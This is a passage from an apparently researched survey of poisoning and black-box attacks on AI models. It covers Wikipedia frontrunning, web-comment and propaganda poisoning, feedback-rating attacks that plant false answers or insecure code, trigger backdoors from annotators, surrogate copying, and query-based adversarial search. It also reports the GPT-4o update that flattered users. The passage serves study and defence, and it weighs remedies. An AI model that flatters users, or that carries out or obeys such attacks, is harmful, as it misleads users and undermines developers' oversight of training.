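Developers train models on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are complete copies that Wikipedia publishes on a schedule. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random time has little chance of ending up in a snapshot. But an attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can make the edit just before then, and the edit will stay in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

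At the time of the study, the snapshots were easy to predict. Wikipedia took one of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, taking nearly a day. If they reached an article nine hours into one snapshot, they would reach it about nine hours into the next. Using Wikipedia's public record of edits, the researchers could predict, to within about half an hour, when the programs would reach most articles. In the same records, about 32% of the edits that volunteers undid had lasted more than an hour.

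From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. The median for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes their snapshots easier to predict.

The researchers calculated these rates without making any edits. The estimates are conservative about timing and assume only one attempt per article, but they do not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive users. At a rate of 6.5%, getting 250 altered articles into one snapshot would take about 3,800 edits in a day, which would probably attract attention. The method seems better suited to changing a few chosen articles.

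Wikipedia matters less for large English models than it once did. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but only a tiny part of Olmo 3's training data. Models in languages with less text online often depend on Wikipedia more heavily, and many of the Wikipedia editions in those languages are easier to attack.

One remedy is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker who can't predict when the snapshot will reach an article has to keep the false edit in place for much longer. Volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism on the English edition, so a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles. Another remedy is to wait before publishing the snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes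 would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

Both remedies have much smaller drawbacks than discarding most of a dataset. A random order may require a longer snapshot, and a delay makes the data a day older and requires somebody to decide which editors to trust. Neither helps against a false statement that no editor notices, and an attacker can choose articles that editors neglect. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness when Carlini and colleagues reported it, but Carlini's team does not report that Wikipedia adopted either remedy.

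These protections do not work for Common Crawl, the main source of text for many language models. Common Crawl has no trusted original version of each page to check a hash against, and no editors who would correct the pages during a delay.

### From a public comment to a training document

Many of the pages in Common Crawl let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches a training corpus with an analysis they call HalfLife, which multiplies three probabilities:

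P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted plain text from the pages with the program Olmo 3's developers had used, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments and discarded the rest along with menus and other clutter. They applied Olmo 3's filters for form, language and quality, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all three. The table shows what these rates mean for 100,000 pages from the crawl.

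| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | | 100,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

About 0.13% of pages therefore end up in the corpus with the planted comment. Getting 250 such documents in, the number that was enough for one simple backdoor, would take

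250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts.

An "attempt" here means trying a page from the crawl, whether or not it has comments. Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages would have them, so an attacker who could find those pages in advance would need far fewer attempts. Software could easily post that many comments.

However, the real task is harder, partly because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiment also averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. Matching the total number of poisoned tokens would take about 8,400 comments in the final corpus, which would require more than 6 million attempts.

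Graf and colleagues also simulated the posting, to avoid harming real websites. They replaced comments that had already appeared on the pages, so the planted text did not have to get past a spam filter or a moderator. In a separate test, they posted to copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, on their own computers, but they had set these up to accept anonymous comments. The estimate also starts with pages that Common Crawl had already collected, whereas a real attacker has to post before the crawler visits and can't be sure that it will. The true rate for a random page is therefore probably below 0.13%, though other developers' filters could let more or less through than Olmo 3's.

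The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so the wording of one comment makes little difference. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the 5.5% for planted comments. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not improve significantly. An attacker would probably gain more from choosing pages likely to pass than from rewording the comments.

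The wording matters more if a developer has a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, as some now do. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the filters. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of cases, while gibberish linked to a trigger survived in only 1.2%. In poison meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70.0% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time. Rewriting therefore removes many backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but it can leave false statements intact.

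### Why advertisements did not work

An advertiser can pay a network to place the same message on thousands of sites, but the message is unlikely to reach a training corpus built from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A browser normally fills these by running a program on the page that requests an advertisement from the network, but Common Crawl saves the page without running such programs.

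Some other crawlers do run scripts, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages with one of those. Most of the slots now filled, but 75.9% displayed the advertisement in a separate frame, and browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading what is inside. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but advertisers wrote none of it. It was automatic topic suggestions from Google and stray program code. These results apply to automated advertising networks. The study left out sponsored articles, which are part of the page but need the site owner's approval.

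### Propaganda in crawls and training sets

Field evidence can show that planted text was crawled, that it entered a training set, or that it changed a model. Evidence of one stage doesn't establish the next, because developers discard most of what they crawl, and a model can train on a page without any noticeable effect on its answers.

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish millions of articles. In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of such material in the Common Crawl archive. According to the audit, the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by publishing a directory of its pages.

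This shows that the articles are in a crawl. To look for traces in a model, DFRLab gave Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab had to use other material.

In one test, DFRLab used a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model had memorised the article and reproduced it almost word for word, which it could hardly have done without training on the text, although its copy may have come from another source. DFRLab did not test whether the model would repeat the claim when asked about the laboratories. RT also publishes for human readers,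 so the case doesn't show that anyone planted the article to influence a model.

In 2023, Common Crawl contained nearly 10,000 pages from one of the sites run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. It concluded that a page in Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in a model's training data. That is true, but the test can't show whether these pages did. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising their wording. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

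DFRLab also examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Many of its pages were in Common Crawl, but those that DFRLab checked contained no article text because the articles, like the advertisements, appear only when a browser runs a script on the page. Press releases on the same sites were in plain text, and the model reproduced one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary almost word for word.

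DFRLab's evidence does not establish its claim that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses". The 40,000 articles are a tiny share of an archive that adds about 2 billion pages a month, and nobody knows how many will pass developers' filters. A small share could still matter on a subject that few other sites cover, as DFRLab argues about the laboratories. But in experiments by Graf and colleagues, planted preferences mostly faded from the larger models after ordinary post-training, so even a page that reaches the training data may have little influence on the finished model.

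In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains linked to the Pravda network. The number of matching documents rose from 3,783 in 2013 to nearly 2 million in 2024. Brandizzi also found 28,918 documents from the same domains in Nemotron, a filtered training set from Nvidia. They were more common in the part Nvidia had rated high quality (30 per million documents) than in the low-quality part (2 per million). Quality filters select for well-written text, and propaganda in the style of a news article can easily meet that standard.

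These documents had reached a training set, but most were probably not propaganda. Brandizzi classed only about 2.68% of the documents from these domains as hardcore propaganda. At that rate, Nemotron would contain fewer than 800 such documents. The list of domains may also have been too broad. "Pravda" means "truth" and appears in the names of established newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia, and about two thirds of the matching documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Brandizzi did not analyse English documents, so the figures can't be combined with DFRLab's count. No one tested a model trained on the data.

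### Campaigns to damage models

Some people openly try to poison training data. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of faulty material. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. According to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), the material includes code with logical errors and other bugs. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) collected 968 text responses and 1,003 code responses from the service, and reports that most of the text resembles technical documentation.

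Website owners can easily put the links online because no moderator has to approve them, but a crawler still has to follow the links and the developer's filters have to keep what it finds. When the project began, Landymore reported that it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could remove the material. The project shows that people are trying to poison models, but the service's output alone is not evidence that any of it has reached a crawl or a training set. The project's aim is also harder to achieve than planting a backdoor, because the bugs are random and the model also learns from a great deal of working code.

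Members of a forum on the discussion site Reddit write absurd false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls the forum r/poison, though a Reddit spokesperson quoted in the article calls it r/poisonai. It began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI-written answer with the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a story that members had posted that month.

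DuckDuckGo's software almost certainly found the posts while searching the web for an answer, which requires no change to a model's weights. AdNews describes the model as having "absorbed" the story, but this is unlikely because the false answer appeared within weeks of the supposed death. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) also explains that DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies.

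The posts could still end up in the training data of a later model. Reddit has left the forum alone because it considers the content "clearly satire", so crawlers may continue to find it. The developers of Olmo 3 built some of their training examples from Reddit posts. A filter that assesses each post separately would lack the context from the rest of the forum that lets a human reader recognise the joke.

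## Changing a model by using it

The members of the Reddit forum depend on a crawler to collect their posts and a filter to keep them. A chatbot's users have a more direct route, because the company that runs it already receives everything they type and every rating they give. These messages and ratings can change the model only if the company later trains on them.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of six US developers as of May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Most, but not all, let users opt out, which an attacker has no reason to do. Ratings can fall under separate rules. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out rates an answer, the company may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model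 training?* describes a similar rule, under which the company stores rated conversations for up to five years.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause the problem, and that the ratings probably made it worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The case suggests that ratings from many users can help shift a widely used model, but it involved no attack and is not evidence that a single user could do the same.

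### Tay, spam reports and fake profiles

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within 16 hours because it was posting racist and other offensive messages. Vassilev and colleagues count this as a real-world case of poisoning. Microsoft's own statements, quoted in Fortune (2016), support that reading. The company promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and later explained, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

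But Tay would also repeat whatever a user told it to, which requires no learning. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a commentator's post, argues that users exploited this feature rather than teaching Tay anything. It quotes The Verge, which searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst were copies of what users had written. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, but Microsoft did not explain how the attack had worked. Some offensive answers, such as one that linked the comedian Ricky Gervais with Hitler, were not copies. Tay could have picked those up from users or from its training data from before its release. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that users changed the model.

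The evidence from Gmail is clearer about what attackers tried. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) describes at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping to shift the filter's boundary in their favour. He does not say whether any of the campaigns worked. Such reports give spammers control of a message's label as well as its content, but senders can do damage without them. The 2008 attack by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages.

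Recommender systems, which suggest products or films based on past ratings, are open to a similar attack. The attacker creates fake customers who rate the target item highly and rate other items much as real customers do. The system then treats the real and fake customers as having similar tastes and recommends the target item to the real ones. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a simple version in which each fake profile gives the other items their average ratings. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) points out that the attacker doesn't need to see the model, only other customers' ratings, which are often public. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang, 2023) reports promising results with just one fake profile.

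These attackers write the whole record the system will train on, whereas a chatbot's user has to work with answers the model writes.

### Rewarding an answer that the model wrote

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, a paper they revised in 2026, found a way around this limit. One of their examples is a made-up animal called a wag. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a question whose answer they want to change, such as what a wag is.
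2. They write a prompt that contains both a true answer and a false one and leaves the model to choose between them at random.
3. They give a thumbs-up when the model produces the false answer, and can give a thumbs-down when it produces the true one.
4. The operator later includes these rated conversations in a round of preference tuning.
5. Other people ask the question in the ordinary way, and the model is now more likely to give the false answer.

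The attacker's prompt has to resemble the ordinary question, or what the model learns from the prompt may not carry over to that question. Hillel and colleagues got better results when they added the question to the end of the prompt. The model also has to give the false answer sometimes but not always.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and the true answer otherwise. A thumbs-up on the false answer moves the model towards it by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain has little room to become more likely. But the attacker gets a chance to reward the false answer in only a share p of attempts. The average effect of one attempt is therefore proportional to

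p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. A patient attacker can still reinforce an unlikely answer, because each thumbs-up has a large effect, but at 1% the attacker needs about 100 attempts to get the answer once.

Offering the model a random choice brings p close to the best value. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 46.67% and Zephyr-7B-beta 68%. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that a stronger model would follow such a prompt, and did not train it.

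### What the ratings changed

The main experiments used Zephyr, a public model with 7 billion parameters, and a tuning method called KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Each standard training set had 2,000 examples, with 10% poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

Hillel and colleagues first measured the effect of preference tuning when the attacker wrote the answers directly into the training data. They then repeated the test with an attacker who had the access of an ordinary user. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer after training.

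| Planted behaviour | Attacker's access | Choice between two answers | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal | Writes training examples directly | 97% | 93% |
| Made-up animal | Ordinary user | 65% (5% before) | Model kept its original answer |
| False financial news | Ordinary user | 80.7% (34% before) | Model kept its original answer |
| Insecure code | Ordinary user | 53% | 60% |

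The 97% and 93% figures do not describe what a chatbot user can do. An ordinary user's ratings had a clear effect when the model had to choose between two answers. The rise from 5% to 65% is better evidence of this than the 65% alone, because a model choosing at random would pick the false answer half the time. Without the ordinary question at the end of the prompt, the figure was 51%.

People usually ask a chatbot open questions, and the false facts mostly did not appear in answers to these, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. An operator would have to accept thousands of strange conversations for the attack to reach even that rate.

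The exception was insecure code, where the planted habit appeared in 60% of the model's answers to open coding requests. The habit was to switch off the check that a program is really connected to the website it requested. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily shift a model towards something it can already do than teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If that is right, the main danger from ordinary users is that they will shift a model from one existing behaviour to another.

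Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine test of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack. The researchers also tried DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They call its effects comparable, but their figures are much smaller, at 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones.

The experiments used a script instead of a live product. The script assembled the rated conversations from prepared answers, and the researchers measured separately how often models would produce such answers. Using prepared answers matters little when the prompt already contains the exact sentence that the attacker wants. But the script also put every poisoned conversation into the training set, whereas a company may discard many of the ratings it collects.

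### Users and annotators

An annotator's work is meant for training, so the operator is much less likely to discard it. Annotators can also have more control over what the model learns, as Rando and Tramèr showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023).

The attacker is an annotator who writes a prompt, sees two answers from the model and marks which one is less harmful. The attacker ends some prompts with a secret trigger word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the trigger.

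The model writes the answers for both this annotator and the chatbot user, but the annotator has two advantages. They compare two answers side by side, and those answers come from a model that has not yet had safety training and is more willing to write something harmful. A user has to get the unwanted answer out of the finished product. Someone who contributes to a public set of comparisons has even more control, because they can write both answers. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-Venom* that such a contributor could make a model mention a chosen person or product favourably or unfavourably by adding poisoned comparisons equal to 1% to 5% of the original dataset.

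| Attacker | Who writes the question | Who writes the answers | What the attacker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user | Attacker | The finished model | Whether one answer is good or bad |
| Annotator | Attacker | A model without safety training | Which of two answers is better |
| Contributor to a public dataset | Attacker | Attacker | Which of two answers is better |

Rando and Tramèr also show that the training method can weaken an attack. In their experiments, a reward model first learns from the comparisons to score answers as the annotators would, and the chatbot then learns from those scores. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. For the backdoor to survive in the chatbot, the attacker had to poison about 5% (roughly 2,100). Fewer were enough when the models trained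 on the data more times or the attack covered only one harmful topic.

Hillel and colleagues trained their chatbot directly on the ratings, without a reward model, so their results may overstate the risk for operators who use one. OpenAI described the GPT-4o ratings as one reward signal among several, which would further reduce an attacker's influence.

### Whether honest ratings drown out the attacker's

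Thousands of honest ratings do not always cancel out those of one malicious user. Hillel and colleagues tested this with the false financial news, mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones. The model still chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. They suggest that most honest feedback concerns other subjects and so does not counteract the planted answer. This fits the evidence from pretraining and fine-tuning that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

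However, the clean examples were general feedback, not honest ratings of answers to the same question. Real users often ask about the stock market, and many would give a thumbs-down to a false report of a crash. Few people ask about an obscure company or a made-up animal, so the attacker may supply most of the ratings on those subjects. Honest ratings should therefore protect popular subjects better than obscure ones, though the experiment did not test this.

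A large operator can also weaken an attack by training on a random sample of its feedback, which reduces the number of poisoned examples used in training. If it collects 10 million ratings and trains on 100,000 of them, an attacker who submitted 100 ratings would get one into the training set on average. The protection is weaker if the operator deliberately picks rare subjects or unusual answers, since those may be the attacker's.

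*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) studies systems that learn from many people's feedback, where some people are honest on most subjects and hostile on others. If most raters on a subject are hostile, no method can recover the truth from the ratings alone, so the system needs checks from another source.

### Restricting feedback and what it costs

Bursztein recommends that operators limit how many examples each user can contribute, or give each further example less weight. Suppose a user's first rating counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. An attacker's 200 ratings from one account would count as about 5.9 full ratings, but the same 200 spread evenly over 20 accounts would count as about 59. These limits make an attack more expensive, but Bursztein notes that they also feed a black market in accounts.

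Limits per account also discard honest feedback. *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes a filter that relied heavily on users' reports, though many users rarely or never reported spam. A strict limit would remove some of the reports from the few people who send many. Privacy measures can also make limits harder to apply. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, so it would have to apply any limit per account before that step.

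Another approach gives more weight to people who have proved reliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes a method that learns a trust value for each rater while it learns what counts as a good answer. Raters who usually agree with the emerging standard gain influence, and those who seem to answer at random lose it. If someone consistently disagrees, the value becomes negative and the method reverses their ratings, so even a consistent liar's ratings become useful. But the method could also reverse the ratings of an expert who is right when most people are wrong. An attacker could earn trust by rating common subjects honestly and then lie about one that few others rate. The method also needs many ratings from each person, which most chatbot users never provide.

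Operators can also review feedback before training on it. The random-choice prompts look odd, and a human reader would probably notice a few hundred of them. A filter could remove every conversation in which the prompt already contains the answer, but it would also remove honest requests to edit a paragraph or choose between two drafts, which are a common and useful source of feedback.

A review can instead look for the examples that could do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who reverses some of the comparisons in a dataset. For a simple class of models, they can calculate before training how much each reversal would matter, which depends on how different the two answers are. Their method removes the comparisons with the greatest potential effect, whether or not anyone has tampered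 with them. A milder version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

Removing these comparisons distorts training even when there is no attack, because comparisons that no one has tampered with can also teach the model a lot. The proof gives the method only limited support, because its general limit on how far a training update can stray is never tighter than the corresponding limit for ordinary training under the same attack. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments, in which removal helped most when the attacker had reversed the most influential comparisons.

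After training, an operator can compare the new model with the old one before releasing it. Bursztein suggests running both on the same traffic and requiring the new one to pass a fixed set of carefully chosen tests. This kind of review failed to stop the GPT-4o update, which did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. The trial was poorly suited to detecting the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data that had probably contributed to it. A test set would also miss a planted answer about a subject that nobody had thought to include. Longer reviews delay updates, which matters more for a spam filter than for a chatbot because a spam campaign can change by the hour, as Taylor and colleagues found.

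The surest restriction is to keep users' feedback out of training. OpenAI does this by default for business customers. A spam filter would lose its main source of information about new kinds of spam. A chatbot's developer has other sources, including paid raters and other models, but would lose a useful warning, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, according to OpenAI.

A compromise is to let users point out problems without letting them decide what the model learns. Rando and Tramèr note that one annotator could write the prompt and another could rank the answers. An operator could divide the work in the same way by collecting the questions that led to bad ratings from users, having the model answer them again and asking someone else to judge the new answers. An attacker could still influence which questions the model trains on, but not which answers it learns to prefer.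 The operator would have to pay for the extra judgements, and the second rater often can't know whether an answer solved the user's problem.

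## What an attacker gains by reading outputs

An operator can refuse to train on anything its users write, but it still has to show them answers. Reading those answers can make other attacks more accurate or reduce the resources they need, and it lets an attacker check whether an attack worked.

### From full scores to plain text

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 62% chance of showing a cat, 30% a dog and 8% a fox. An attacker who wants the answer "dog" makes a small change to the picture, and the scores become 61%, 31% and 8%. What the attacker learns depends on how much the service reveals:

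- With full scores, the attacker sees the dog's score rise and keeps the change.
- With only the top score, the attacker sees the cat's score fall but not which other class gained.
- With only a label, the attacker sees "cat" both times and learns that the change was not enough.
- With only text, as from most chatbots, the attacker sees an answer without its probability, but can ask again and count how often each answer appears.

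An answer with a probability of 10% has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent tries.

Commercial image services often return scores for only a few of the most likely labels. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found only one designed for attackers who see just these top scores. Most of the others assumed that the attacker sees scores for every label, sees labels without scores, or makes no queries.

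### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can use a model's answers as labels for a training set of their own. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a classifier of handwritten digits. An online service had trained it for them without revealing its design, and it returned only labels. The attack has four steps:

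1. The attacker draws 100 digits and asks the target to label them.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on the labelled digits.
3. For each example, the attacker works out which small changes would most affect the surrogate's answer, and makes a new example by applying them.
4. The attacker asks the target to label the new examples, adds them to the set and trains the surrogate again.

Each round doubles the set, so six rounds produce 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 examples. The choice of examples matters, because surrogates trained on the target's answers to random noise learned nothing useful.

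The finished surrogate recognised only 67.00% of test digits, but when Papernot and colleagues altered digits to fool it, the target misread 78.72% of them. Another surrogate, which started from 150 digits in a standard test collection, recognised 81.20% of test digits, and the target misread 84.24% of the digits altered to fool that surrogate. An inaccurate surrogate can therefore be good enough for an attack if its boundaries between classes resemble the target's. The alterations were large, at up to 30% of the range from black to white, though people could still read the digits.

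The surrogate's architecture appears to affect the attack more than Papernot and colleagues conclude. They say it has little effect, but in a test against a model they had trained themselves, a surrogate with the target's architecture fooled it 76% of the time, while eight others ranged from 43% to 66%.

They also describe staying under a quota by doubling for only a few rounds, then extending only a random selection of examples. With three rounds of doubling and then 400 new examples in each of the next three rounds, the total would be 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries.

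According to Suya and colleagues, surrogate training of this kind fails on complex image tasks. One newer method of copying a model used at least 4 million queries on classifiers of small CIFAR-10 images. But attacks on real products can succeed with a partial copy. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who trained a surrogate of a commercial email filter and used what they learned from it to get past the real filter. A surrogate can also help an attacker prepare poisoned data for the target's next version, if the poison transfers.

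### Searching for an input the model misjudges

An outsider with access to scores can estimate a gradient without the model's weights, by measuring the effect of each small change to an image. They raise one colour value slightly and query the model, lower it slightly and query again, and compare the two scores. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so measuring them all takes

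3,072 × 2 = 6,144 queries.

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, one step of the search would take 301,056 queries, and the search may need many steps.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once, in random directions. For each random pattern u, they queried the image x with a little of the pattern added and again with the same amount subtracted. With n patterns of strength σ, the estimated gradient is

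(1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] u

where P is the score of the label the attacker wants. Patterns that raise the score a lot count heavily, and those that make no difference drop out. Fifty patterns take 100 queries however large the image is. The estimate is rough, but a search only needs steps that point in a useful direction on average.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on a classifier trained on ImageNet, trying to make it assign each image a randomly chosen wrong label. When the attacker could see the scores for all classes, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and took a median of 11,550 queries.

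When only the top score is visible, the attacker can't see the wanted label's score until that label comes first. Ilyas and colleagues started with a picture that already had the wanted label and gradually blended in the original image, keeping the label on top. This took a median of 49,624 queries and succeeded 93.6% of the time. When only the label was visible, they added random noise to each candidate many times and used how often the wanted label still came first in place of the missing score. Each measurement took many queries, so the median rose to 2.7 million, with a success rate of 90%. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, which one commercial service charged at the time, the three medians come to about $28, $119 and $6,480.

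Attacks now need fewer queries than they did in 2018, typically under 1,000 according to the NIST taxonomy. The difficulty can still vary greatly with the attacker's goal and which outputs the attacker sees. Suya and colleagues report that attackers who see the model's full scores can often cause an error of any kind in under 100 queries. But when the attacker needed a particular wrong label and saw only labels, the best method succeeded just 20% of the time within 10,000 queries.

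Suya and colleagues also show how an unfair comparison can make a new attack look better than it is. One paper compared its new attack, which used four surrogates and averaged 1,242 queries, with an older attack called Square, which used no surrogates and averaged 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same four surrogates. They prepared altered images on the surrogates, tried them on the target, and ran the full search only for images that failed. Every attack succeeded, and Square's average fell to 117 queries. That average would result if 95% of the prepared images worked on the first try and the rest took an average of 2,317 queries. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only when they have the same feedback, data and surrogates.

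More information doesn't always produce a stronger attack. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square attack to use only the top score. Their version beat the one earlier method for that setting but mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label. Attackers have probably not yet learned to use the top score well.

Even a few queries to the target can help an attacker who relies on surrogates and would otherwise have to guess when to stop altering an image. The surrogates are a poor guide to this. In tests by Suya and colleagues, the images fooled the surrogates almost at once, but success against the target kept rising long afterwards. One method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with more computing time. Against a target trained to resist altered images, though, another method did best after about ten steps.

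### Making a classifier do a different job

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, used the same kind of access to try to make a classifier sort faces by ethnicity, age or gender. The classifier, FalconsAI, separates safe images from those with sexual or violent content. They looked for a fixed pattern of colour changes and distortions that, when added to every face, would make FalconsAI label one group "safe" and the other "unsafe".

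The search began with 32 random patterns. Each round tested every pattern on 800 faces, kept the best and recombined them. A thousand rounds would take

32 × 800 × 1,000 = 25.6 million queries.

The best pattern separated faces labelled black from faces labelled white with 86% accuracy. For age and gender, accuracy was only 64% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor, but the patterns rely on associations that the classifier had already learned, not on anything an attacker planted. The attack isn't fully black-box, because it starts from a map of the image regions that matter most to the classifier, and the method they cite for making such maps normally requires gradients. They ran each search in about five hours on a desktop computer, with no online service counting their queries. An attacker would also need thousands of labelled faces, which might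 be enough to train a separate classifier. The experiment is stronger evidence that scores can reveal traits unrelated to a model's task than it is of a new practical threat to online services.

Known attackers use much simpler methods. The NIST taxonomy describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 deliberate attempts at evasion among them, using techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

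### Checking whether poison worked

An attacker who has poisoned the training data can query the finished model to find out whether the poison took effect, and needs to see only the labels or text it outputs. This takes much less effort than searching for a weakness, because the attacker already knows the trigger. If a backdoor works 2% of the time and the tries are independent, 149 queries give a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

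An attacker can also use a model's outputs to guide the next attempt. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) planted examples meant to make a language model reveal a secret number from its training data. The trained model gave the secret a probability of 9% with 50 poisoned examples and 44% with 100, but the attack was weaker with 500 or 1,000 than with 100. An attacker who couldn't see the outputs might have assumed that adding more poisoned examples always helped.

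An attacker can adjust the poison only if the owner retrains the model, and someone who posts text on the web may wait a year for that. If the outputs show no effect, the attacker doesn't know whether a filter removed the text or later training erased its effect.

### Using poison to extract private data

An attacker who can both write to the training data and query the model can also learn about other people's data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and labels a new input by a vote among the most similar ones.

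Suppose the classifier uses three neighbours. The attacker has a copy of a patient's record, whose correct label is "ill", and wants to know whether the record is in the training data. They add one copy labelled "ill", one copy labelled "healthy" and a very slightly altered copy also labelled "healthy". Then they submit the record as a query.

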